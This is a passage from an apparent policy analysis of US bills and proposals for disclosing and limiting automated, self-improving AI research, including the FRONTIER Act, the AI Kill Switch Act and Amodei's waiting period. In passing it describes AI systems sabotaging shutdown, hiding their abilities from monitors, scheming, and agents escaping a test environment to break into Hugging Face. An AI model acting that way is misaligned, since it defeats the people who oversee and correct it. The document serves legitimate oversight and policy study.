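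Luján argued that the difficulty was "not a lack of congressional interest" but that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Responsibility for AI is divided among committees on security, energy, finance, labour and other subjects. He thought that task forces and caucuses had helped members learn but could not build lasting expertise. He also wanted Congress to examine AI researchers' warnings seriously without assuming that every prediction would come true. Congress had not managed to do this. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate working group had recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and its safeguards, and Congress did little to follow it up.

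In November the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, published *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance for Action…* (2026), which proposes a committee with members from both chambers. The proposal's focus on automated AI research makes it narrower than Luján's idea. A narrow task would help, because a committee responsible for everything about AI could easily spend its time on data centres and chatbots, which affect more voters directly.

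House members meanwhile set up an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. More than two dozen representatives have joined. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus plans to work out what happened with help from contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. It could do this faster than a committee. But a caucus is a voluntary group that cannot compel anyone, so it would depend on the companies' goodwill, much as Casar did.

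A select committee could have stronger powers. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker of the House in January, declined in October to rule one out. In November, according to Lau and colleagues, Semafor reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Van Hollen had supported a joint committee, but on December 1 he lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who has not said whether he supports one.

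The chairs have a self-interested reason to resist the proposal, but their resistance also shows a practical problem with it. Luján's committee would hold hearings and make recommendations, while the existing committees would still handle most of the legislation. If the leaders of those committees resented the new committee, they could ignore its findings.

### What the new majorities have promised

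Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, which will give them control of the committees and their subpoenas. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The new majorities therefore have a reason to act on AI, though voters who object to data centres may have no view on who should supervise automated research.

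Lawmakers have so far been most specific about Nvidia. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects their promises up to December 1, many of which concern the company's chip sales to China and Trump's part in returning Jensen Huang to his job as chief executive after a scandal over his relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. The hearings announced for early December, including one before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, were also about Nvidia. Lau and colleagues list AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects that Democrats and outside groups want to pursue, but this is a separate issue from disclosing how much research AI is doing.

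Zoe Lofgren, who is in line to chair the House science committee, named AI, quantum technology and fusion as her three legislative priorities. She expected AI to be the hardest because it has become more partisan, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. Her committee would be well suited to question developers about automated research, but she also plans to investigate Trump's cuts to science funding.

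Some campaigners do not trust the likely chairs to press the industry. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* reports that AI investors, executives and political committees have given heavily to the five House Democrats on the party's AI commission, including Lofgren and Josh Gottheimer. Leading the Future, one of those political committees, endorsed Gottheimer and spent more than $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among the committee's largest donors.

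Donations are a good reason to watch whom these members subpoena, but they do not prove that a member will go easy on a company, and Gottheimer has publicly questioned whether Trump's task force will achieve anything. Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* reports that after the election, more than 50 groups asked Schumer and Jeffries to keep allies of the big technology companies from becoming relevant committee chairs.

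Other Democrats did not want to wait for January. In late November Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that the companies' most powerful models could not be released safely. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until next year, and Senator Mark Kelly called for "independent examiners in these companies, now" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*). Kelly's examiners would resemble the embedded evaluators that Amodei had proposed in September, and could watch research as it happened, unlike a committee that meets every few weeks.

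Hawley will lose his chairmanship when the majority changes. A Democrat will then decide whether to pursue his 16 questions, and whether to add one asking if people or AI are doing OpenAI's research.

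## The case for making companies disclose how far their research is automated

Several groups of researchers and legislators want AI companies to report routinely how much of their research is automated. A committee chair can ask OpenAI whether people or AI systems are doing its research, but usually does so only after something has gone wrong. Developers use new models in their own laboratories before anyone outside can try them, so the first signs that AI has taken over research, or that progress is speeding up as a result, will appear in the companies' internal records. A government that cannot see those records cannot check the developers' claims.

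Officials who suspect the companies of exaggerating need the records as much as those who are alarmed by their claims. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes how some observers see researchers' use of AI tools as the start of a self-improvement loop, while others see something more mundane. Better data would help settle which view is right.

Developers publish some figures, but these are hard to compare. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's claim that AI did 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March. Anthropic's better-known figure of over 80 percent was for code, so both may be accurate. OpenAI and Google have said only that they use AI in nearly all of their technical work, so an official could not tell which of the three companies had automated the most. CSET calls the available evidence "patchy" and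 almost entirely dependent on what companies volunteer.

RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government, reached a similar conclusion in October 2026. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, propose a taxonomy of self-improvement activity and policy options meant to work whether progress turns out fast or slow. They found no systematic reporting of:

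- the share of research that AI systems do
- the computing power that goes to experiments directed by AI
- how much of a model's improvement comes from ideas that AI generated

They also found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, though a company could have built such a system without telling anyone.

Sarma and colleagues give another reason for governments to want this information. AI research agents have the same access as trusted employees to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who compromised an agent could subtly influence the models it helps to build. This danger exists even if automation never speeds up progress.

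### What existing rules reveal

Chan and colleagues found that current rules reveal little about internal research. The laws themselves largely support this finding, though they fall short in different ways.

California's SB 53 imposes the clearest duties on internal use. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company will get around human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set out in writing, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

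However, these summaries are about catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A company whose AI systems designed and ran every experiment could truthfully report that it had found no such risk, and would not have to disclose that AI was doing the research.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires frameworks that cover models used internally. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. But neither law requires any disclosure specific to automated research, as Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Neither would even have required OpenAI to disclose the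 break-in at Hugging Face. In California, losing control of a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

Illinois's SB 315 stands out because it requires independent audits, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals. An auditor with access to a company can learn much more than an official who reads a summary. But the auditor may have no reason to examine research automation if the audit only checks whether the company followed its own framework and that framework does not cover the subject.

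Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider when they look for systemic risks. But developers send their reports to the European Commission's AI Office around the time a model goes on the market, so a model built only for a company's own researchers may never appear in one. The code also covers what a model can do rather than how much research it does, and a company could have a very capable model while people still do most of the research.

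No rule yet requires a company to disclose how much of its research is automated. California's law covers internal use of AI but doesn't mention research automation. The European code mentions it, but focuses on models for sale.

Of California's two auditor laws of 2026, SB 813 began as a plan for the state to recognise private bodies that would certify AI models, and AB 1405 began as a plan to make AI auditors enrol with the state. Accreditation should help to keep out auditors who are unqualified or too close to the companies. But an accredited auditor can confirm a company's automation figures only if the company has produced some, and accreditation does not require companies to do so.

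### What companies would report

Proposals for more disclosure go back at least to April 2025, when *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* called on developers to tell their home governments quickly about certain serious risks. It also recommended that developers watch for AI agents misusing computing power, for example by starting training runs without permission.

Chan and colleagues propose standardised reports to governments and outside auditors. They group the information by the question it would help to answer:

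| Question | What companies would report |
|---|---|
| How likely is an intelligence explosion? | How far shortages of computing power or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow training runs are holding back progress. How the company divides research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. |
| Has one begun? | The fraction of research contributions that come from AI, and the pace of progress, such as how quickly training becomes more efficient. |
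| Are people still in control? | How the company decides to use a model more widely inside its laboratories, where AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions, who oversees it, and what has gone wrong. |

Economists need the spending figures to estimate r, the number that determines whether automated research would accelerate. Without these figures, they have had to estimate research labour by counting authors on published papers. That is a poor measure of work inside companies that publish little, and it leaves out research done by AI systems.

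Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments consider having outsiders evaluate AI systems before companies use them internally, or placing auditors inside some companies. American regulators already work on site in other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants.

The Institute for Progress has a longer list of measures. Some of the most useful are changes in the number of human research staff, how often people review each type of task that AI performs, and the gap in ability between a company's internal and public models. The list also includes how much computing power goes to AI-designed experiments compared with human-designed ones.

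However, the think tank recommends that companies share most of these measurements voluntarily, with encouragement from employees and industry bodies, rather than being forced to by law. It would reserve legal duties for risk management plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection, and the documents that set out how a model should behave. Jack Clark of Anthropic welcomed the proposals in his newsletter, *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026). He compared them to adding pedals and sensors to a car, so that the industry could slow down or change course in a crisis.

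Today's patchy evidence came from an arrangement close to voluntary publication, and companies with alarming figures have the most reason to withhold them. The Institute for Progress has a stronger case against forcing companies to publish their figures than against requiring them to report to the government. Mandatory but confidential reports, which Chan and colleagues' proposal allows, would avoid many of the problems of forced publication while still giving officials figures from every major developer.

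### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. It grew out of a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. The bill was introduced on July 23 and has three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a record of the bill's progress.

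The bill applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its requirements increase with a company's size:

- Every frontier developer would report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours and state whether they involved internal use.
- A large developer would also publish a risk framework, pay for an annual audit, and send a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months or on another agreed schedule. Large means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.
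- A very large developer would also hire a licensed verification organisation, which would see unredacted records and report at least every six months. The thresholds here are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

Loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final one would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding.

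All this would give the federal government much more information about internal deployment than it has now. But the quarterly summary closely follows California's, with a similar definition of catastrophic risk, and the bill does not name any measure of research automation. Its ban on false statements also applies only to the public reports that accompany a new model, although the general federal law against lying to agencies would probably cover the quarterly summary. Officials could get automation figures without another act of Congress by writing a rule that requires very large developers to add them to the report they file after each outside assessment.

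The bill's thresholds are another weakness. Chan and colleagues would apply the strictest duties to companies whose AI is especially good at AI research. The bill bases its thresholds on computing power and money instead, so a well-funded company with no product to sell could do advanced automated research without having to send quarterly summaries. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If AI research makes training more efficient, a developer might be able to build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the bill would not cover it.

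Outside checks would also start late, possibly after March 2028, OpenAI's target date for its automated researcher. If the bill became law in March 2027, officials could take 180 days to write the licensing rules. Even if they licensed a verification organisation the day that period ended, a very large developer could wait until late August 2028 to hire one.

Trahan has been rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report from November that her new version would require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. This would address the main omission, but its effect would depend heavily on how the final text defines "little". If the duty began only once people had almost no part in the work, a company could automate most of its research before it had to report anything. Requiring companies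 to report the level of human involvement from the start would be more useful, because officials could then see it fall.

According to the Institute for Progress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require companies to report any internal model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. A company would have to report this ability even if nothing had gone wrong. But research agents usually work on tasks that somebody has given them, so a company's lawyers might argue that the requirement doesn't cover them because they were prompted.

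### A quarterly report from an invented company

An imaginary developer, Larkfield, shows what officials could learn from better reports. Suppose the law required it to submit these figures:

| | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Computing power used for experiments, in units | 100 | 150 |
| Share of it used for experiments that AI designed | 15% | 40% |
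| Changes that AI made to the training software | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of those changes that a person reviewed | 60% | 30% |
| Fall in the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard | 20% | 20% |
| Critical safety incidents | 0 | 0 |

The computing power Larkfield used for AI-designed experiments rose fourfold, from 15 units to 60, while the amount used for experiments designed by people rose slightly, from 85 units to 90. Larkfield was adding AI research to what its staff already did. An official who saw only that the AI-designed share had risen from 15 to 40 percent would miss this and might think AI was replacing the company's researchers.

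The figures on review are more worrying. People checked 6,000 changes in each quarter, which suggests they could not handle more, while the number that nobody checked rose from 4,000 to 14,000. A law that required companies to report only incidents would not have revealed this.

There is no sign yet of faster progress. Training became more efficient at the same rate in both quarters, although Larkfield used 50 percent more computing power for experiments in the second. Perhaps the AI systems had poor ideas, or good ideas were getting harder to find. The experiments might also have produced discoveries that Larkfield had not yet used in a training run. The official could not tell which explanation was right, so could not predict what would happen when AI designed 80 percent of the experiments.

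The official also could not tell whether the 14,000 unreviewed changes were dangerous. Most might have been trivial, or another AI system might have checked them. The table does not show whether any of the improvement came from AI's ideas, which is the item on RAND's list most directly relevant to self-improvement.

But the official would know what to ask next, and could send an auditor to examine a sample of the unreviewed changes. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, Larkfield could instead write that it had assessed the risks of internal use and found them acceptable. That might be true, but the official would have no reason to ask about the changes.

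### Secrets, gaming and leaks

Companies can reasonably object that details of their research automation are commercially valuable. A rival that knew how a company divided its computing power could work out which research methods that company considered most promising. The Institute for Progress replies that most leading developers in the United States and China probably know the general technical facts already, and that the public interest in a particular company's automation outweighs its commercial concerns. It makes an exception for major breakthroughs. It also notes that companies used to be more open. OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design and training in 2020, and Google published detailed findings in 2022 on how its models improve with more data and computing power.

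Competition among developers has become much fiercer since then, so the historical comparison is weak evidence. Confidential reporting is a better answer to concerns about trade secrets. The FRONTIER Act would let companies remove trade secrets from what they publish if they gave the government the full version. It is also harder for OpenAI to call its overall level of automation a secret after asking for a law requiring companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement.

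Companies could also manipulate the figures in either direction. A developer seeking investment might exaggerate how much AI does, while one that feared regulation might have an employee click "approve" on every experiment and then describe the work as directed by people. Even an honest company would struggle to count some contributions, such as the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra that came from researchers' conversations with Codex.

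Using several measures makes cheating harder, because a company would have to falsify all of them consistently. If ten employees approved 5,000 experiments a day, an auditor would realise that they were not really supervising them. But disclosure only works if somebody competent reads the reports. The Institute for Progress recommends that CAISI have a workforce of 184, at least $84 million a year and the ability to place staff inside developers. Officials would also need to know how to respond to a worrying figure. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that has started a project on self-improving AI, says there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring or a pause.

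The risk of leaks is harder to dismiss. A government office that held detailed reports from every frontier developer would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The FRONTIER Act would limit access to officials who needed the information, and companies could make auditors read sensitive records on their premises. But it would let every state attorney general choose to receive the quarterly summaries, which could put copies in dozens of offices with varying security. The government could reduce the risk by collecting only summary figures and leaving the underlying records at the company for inspectors to examine. A spy who obtained Larkfield's table, for example, would learn how much research AI was doing but not how to reproduce any of it.

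### What would happen to state laws

The FRONTIER Act would create new federal duties and, in exchange, stop states from imposing their own on the same subjects. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that a single national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Developers operate nationwide, and reporting the same incident to several states on different forms and by different deadlines would not make anyone much safer. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws this provision is meant to displace.

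The June draft's preemption clause had already drawn opposition. Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) reports that critics of the clause included the consumer group Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, while two technology trade associations supported the draft. The leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". States were also wary because a December 2025 executive order had directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws it considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected.

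The June draft would have blocked state laws for three years unless Congress renewed the ban. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date. Its ban also extends further than its own requirements, because states could not make developers disclose the "characteristics, capabilities, training, or deployment" of a model for reasons related to catastrophic risk. If California required the automation figures that the federal bill leaves out, developers could argue that the state law was void.

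Trahan's new version would reportedly override only state laws weaker than the federal one. California could then add its own reporting duties, but companies would lose much of the uniformity they want. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. In September he hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits.

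That agreement may not be enough to pass Trahan's version. She may go ahead without Obernolte, and the new House majority could approve the bill without Republican votes. In the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, the 56 Democrats would still need at least four Republicans, some of whom may insist on stronger preemption.

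## The case for legal limits on self-improving AI

Disclosure would let officials watch a company hand its research over to AI but not slow the process. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but researchers could gradually lose control of their work without any one model posing such a risk. Supporters of limits want officials to be able to intervene earlier. Amodei argued in a June 2026 essay that transparency laws were not enough, and Anthropic released a legislative proposal on model testing alongside it.

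Supporters also point to competition between developers. A company that slows down alone may fall behind, which discourages even those that want to slow down. In September Amodei wrote that some useful ways for companies to coordinate their pace were "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. A law that slowed every American developer would avoid both problems.

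### Requests from inside the industry

In a July 2026 open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies asked government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group. The letter did not say when anyone should use these tools to slow AI research down. The AI Futures Project thought it might be better to start with domestic rules than to wait for an international agreement.

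In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi quotes a sympathetic commenter who admitted having no idea how to measure a speed limit on AI. Anyone drafting a bill to impose one would have to solve that problem.

In his September essay, Amodei explained why he now wanted to slow down, although he had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause. He wrote that models in 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could have learned little from them about those dangers. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, models showed many of the problems researchers needed to understand. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

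That month, OpenAI called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", which suggests duties that depend on what a model can do rather than on its cost or size. But the call does not specify which capabilities should trigger a rule or what a company would then have to stop doing. Common Dreams reported that Amodei's November outline had more detail and more explicit limits than the proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI.

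### Shutdown orders and tests before release

The mildest of the bills is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on July 23. It would make large AI companies keep the ability to shut down their systems. They would also have 15 days to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security, and the secretary could then order a company to slow or stop the system involved. Incidents include:

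- sabotage of an instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from whatever monitors it
- loss of control, which includes a system's pursuit of a goal that its developer did not intend

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the Hugging Face break-in began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. A lawyer could argue otherwise, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and OpenAI's agents had escaped theirs. The drafters probably did not have the break-in in mind, since the draft is dated July 13, about a week before OpenAI disclosed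 its part in it.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, in September 2025. Its requirements would apply before any incident occurred. A company could not deploy an advanced system unless it took part in an Energy Department testing programme, and violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Congress Docket, which summarises legislation, reports that the bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it. The bill's list of adverse incidents includes loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, serious erosion of civil liberties, and "scheming behavior".

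Both bills address the effects an AI system has or might have on the outside world, but neither restricts using AI to build better AI.

### A waiting period

On November 30, 2026, Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He used "full" to mean that a model builds its successor with no human involvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, quotes him calling this "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He thought current models could not do it but might be able to in the near future.

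For the speed limit, Amodei suggested requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones. This would give people time to study each new model before it helped build another. A qualified agency could extend the wait. He compared the limit to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Anthropic adopted a shorter version itself. The company will not use a model that "advances the frontier" for research on future models during the first 14 days after training it, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Safety research is exempt, and Amodei said the period might get longer. The difference between 14 and 60 days roughly indicates how much further Anthropic would go if its competitors had to do the same.

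Anthropic had also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues it found in its internal systems. The company also paused general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

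A 60-day wait would delay research by less than 60 days, because the company could keep using its previous model. Suppose a new model lets researchers work 20 percent faster. In 60 days with the old model, they would do work that takes 50 days with the new one, so they would lose ten days. They would lose 30 days if the new model doubled their speed, and 54 if it made them ten times as fast. The rule would therefore have little effect while each model is only slightly better than the last, and a much larger effect if progress began to accelerate rapidly.

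Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the total effect using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate. In their estimate, a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. If the pattern holds, a 90-day wait would delay it by about six months. These figures depend on a speculative model of a process that nobody has observed. Still, they suggest that the waiting period alone would fall well short of the year or two that Amodei wanted.

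### Bans until safeguards exist

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants to prohibit self-improving models until the government has safeguards in place. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act, which he was planning to introduce in late September. The bill would prohibit recursive self-improvement until a new federal agency approved it. The same ban would apply to any model that rewrites its own basic goals or alters the controls meant to contain it or shut it down. The agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, and auditors inside each laboratory would report to it.

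Khanna said he based the bill on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and not on what AI executives asked for. But the auditors in his bill closely resemble Amodei's embedded evaluators. The bigger difference is that Khanna's bill would require a company to get permission before using self-improving AI at all, while under Amodei's plan the company could go ahead after a waiting period unless the agency stepped in.

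The strictest proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on September 23, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. The length of the pause would therefore depend heavily on how quickly the government set up a cabinet department. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and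 get approval before releasing it.

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their early summary, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That definition might have covered models already on sale. Their later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human abilities across most domains. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity.

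The bill also restricts some weaker systems that have "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction, or modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

| Proposal | What it restrains | Who or what it covers | Enforcer | Penalties | Status in early December 2026 |
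|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems involved in an incident outside testing | Systems that took over $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year | Department of Homeland Security | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | In a House committee |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Deployment without government testing | Systems above 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department | At least $1 million a day | Introduced in September 2025 but not law |
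| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new model to develop later ones | Models that advance the frontier | An agency for Congress to choose | For Congress to decide | An outline, not a bill |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Models that improve themselves or change their own controls | Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind | A new licensing agency | Criminal penalties for disabling safeguards or knowingly deploying an unauthorised system | Announced in September |
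| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced development | For the pause, systems of at least 10²⁵ operations | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Up to 20 years in prison, forfeiture of assets, loss of permission to operate | In committee in both chambers |

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the Sanders and Casar bill as unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, although several employees of AI companies had endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. The Democratic majorities elected in November improve its chances of a hearing, but Trump could veto it, and the Democrats will not have the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override him. Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence,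 "not rein it in", and his Executive Order 14409 ruled out mandatory licensing before new models are released.

### One company under five proposals

A hypothetical company's latest model writes 80 percent of its training code, while people choose every experiment. The company spent $300 million on computing power to train the model, using more than 10²⁶ operations, and earned $2 billion from it last year. Nothing has gone wrong. Anthropic described its own work in similar terms in June 2026.

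Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would have to be able to shut the model down, but Homeland Security could not order a shutdown because there has been no incident. The AI Risk Evaluation Act would require the company to submit the model for testing before deployment, but would not stop the model from writing code for the next model.

Amodei's waiting period would apply to the company's next frontier model, regardless of who chose the experiments. The current model would keep writing training code during the wait. Research would slow a little, but the company would work the same way.

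Khanna's bill is harder to apply because the company has been breaking the ban under OpenAI's broad definition of recursive self-improvement, but not under Anthropic's June definition, which requires full autonomy. Either way, the company would need a licence to train its next model, so the agency could still set conditions on the research.

Only the Sanders and Casar bill would certainly stop the work, because of the model's size. During the pause, the company could not train a successor even if people wrote all the code. After the pause, it is less clear whether the bill would still stop the work. Casar said the bill would halt AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans", and this company's AI is working with humans. But a model that writes training code might still count as able to modify its own functions.

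Now suppose the company also lets the model choose the experiments. Khanna's ban would clearly apply, and the model would probably count as having precursor characteristics under the Sanders and Casar bill. Nothing would change under the two milder bills, and the basic waiting period would stay the same. Amodei wants the speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but after waiting 90 days a company could let its model build a successor alone, unless the agency extended the wait or the company failed one of his other requirements.

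### Defining what to limit

The disagreement over Khanna's bill would matter in court. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from research done almost entirely by people to research done by AI alone. That is reasonable in an academic paper, but a criminal law with a definition that broad could make an ordinary coding assistant illegal. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that by the term Casar meant models that build better versions of themselves without human input. That definition is clearer, but a company could evade it by adding token human approvals.

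A waiting period avoids much of this difficulty, because officials can count days more easily than they can judge who is directing research. They would still have to decide when a model "advances the frontier". A developer could make many small updates and claim that none advanced the frontier. It could also use a partly trained model before the waiting period began, or describe its work as safety research. A law would need to cover the total improvement from a series of updates, and give inspectors the right to see which models the developer's researchers were using.

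Thresholds based on computing power are also easy to check, but they are a poor measure of how much of the research is automated. In the test case, the pause applied to the company only because it applied to every company of that size.

### Who would control the regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei worried about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Freedom Bunker reports that Le Pogam called the regulator the plan's single point of failure.

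The AI Kill Switch Act shows why it is reasonable to worry that officials could misuse such powers. The homeland security secretary's order would take effect even if the company appealed. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and no reply within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to decide. The bill's definition of loss of control is also broad. It covers an AI agent that pursues a goal its developer did not intend, even if the consequences are trivial, so an official who wanted an excuse to act against a company could probably find one.

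The bill contains some protections. The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, order only what is proportionate to the incident, and send Congress a report. The report would be useful because the Commerce Department gave little public explanation for its June order to Anthropic. The bill would be safer if orders expired after a few days unless a judge approved them.

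Le Pogam also argued that expensive rules favour the large companies that help to write them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, lent this some support by saying that the only federal bill Anthropic had backed was an industry draft that would preempt some state laws and restrict the government's power to block dangerous models. But the effect on competition depends on the rule. The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt startups with less than $500 million in revenue from their models. Licensing would be harder on newcomers, particularly with Khanna's requirement for extensive liability insurance. The waiting period might even help companies that are behind if it applied only to models that advance the frontier, because they could start using a model that merely caught up as soon as it was ready.

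### What a limit would cost

ITIF, a technology policy think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake" (2026). Its president, Daniel Castro, said more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Amodei takes these benefits just as seriously, and has written that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

Casar replied that his bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs too. Hospitals could probably keep using models that companies had already released. But if the bill bars companies from modifying or fine-tuning large models during the pause, as The Standard describes, it might stop them from fixing a dangerous flaw in a model that millions of people use. The sponsors could avoid this by adding an exception for safety repairs.

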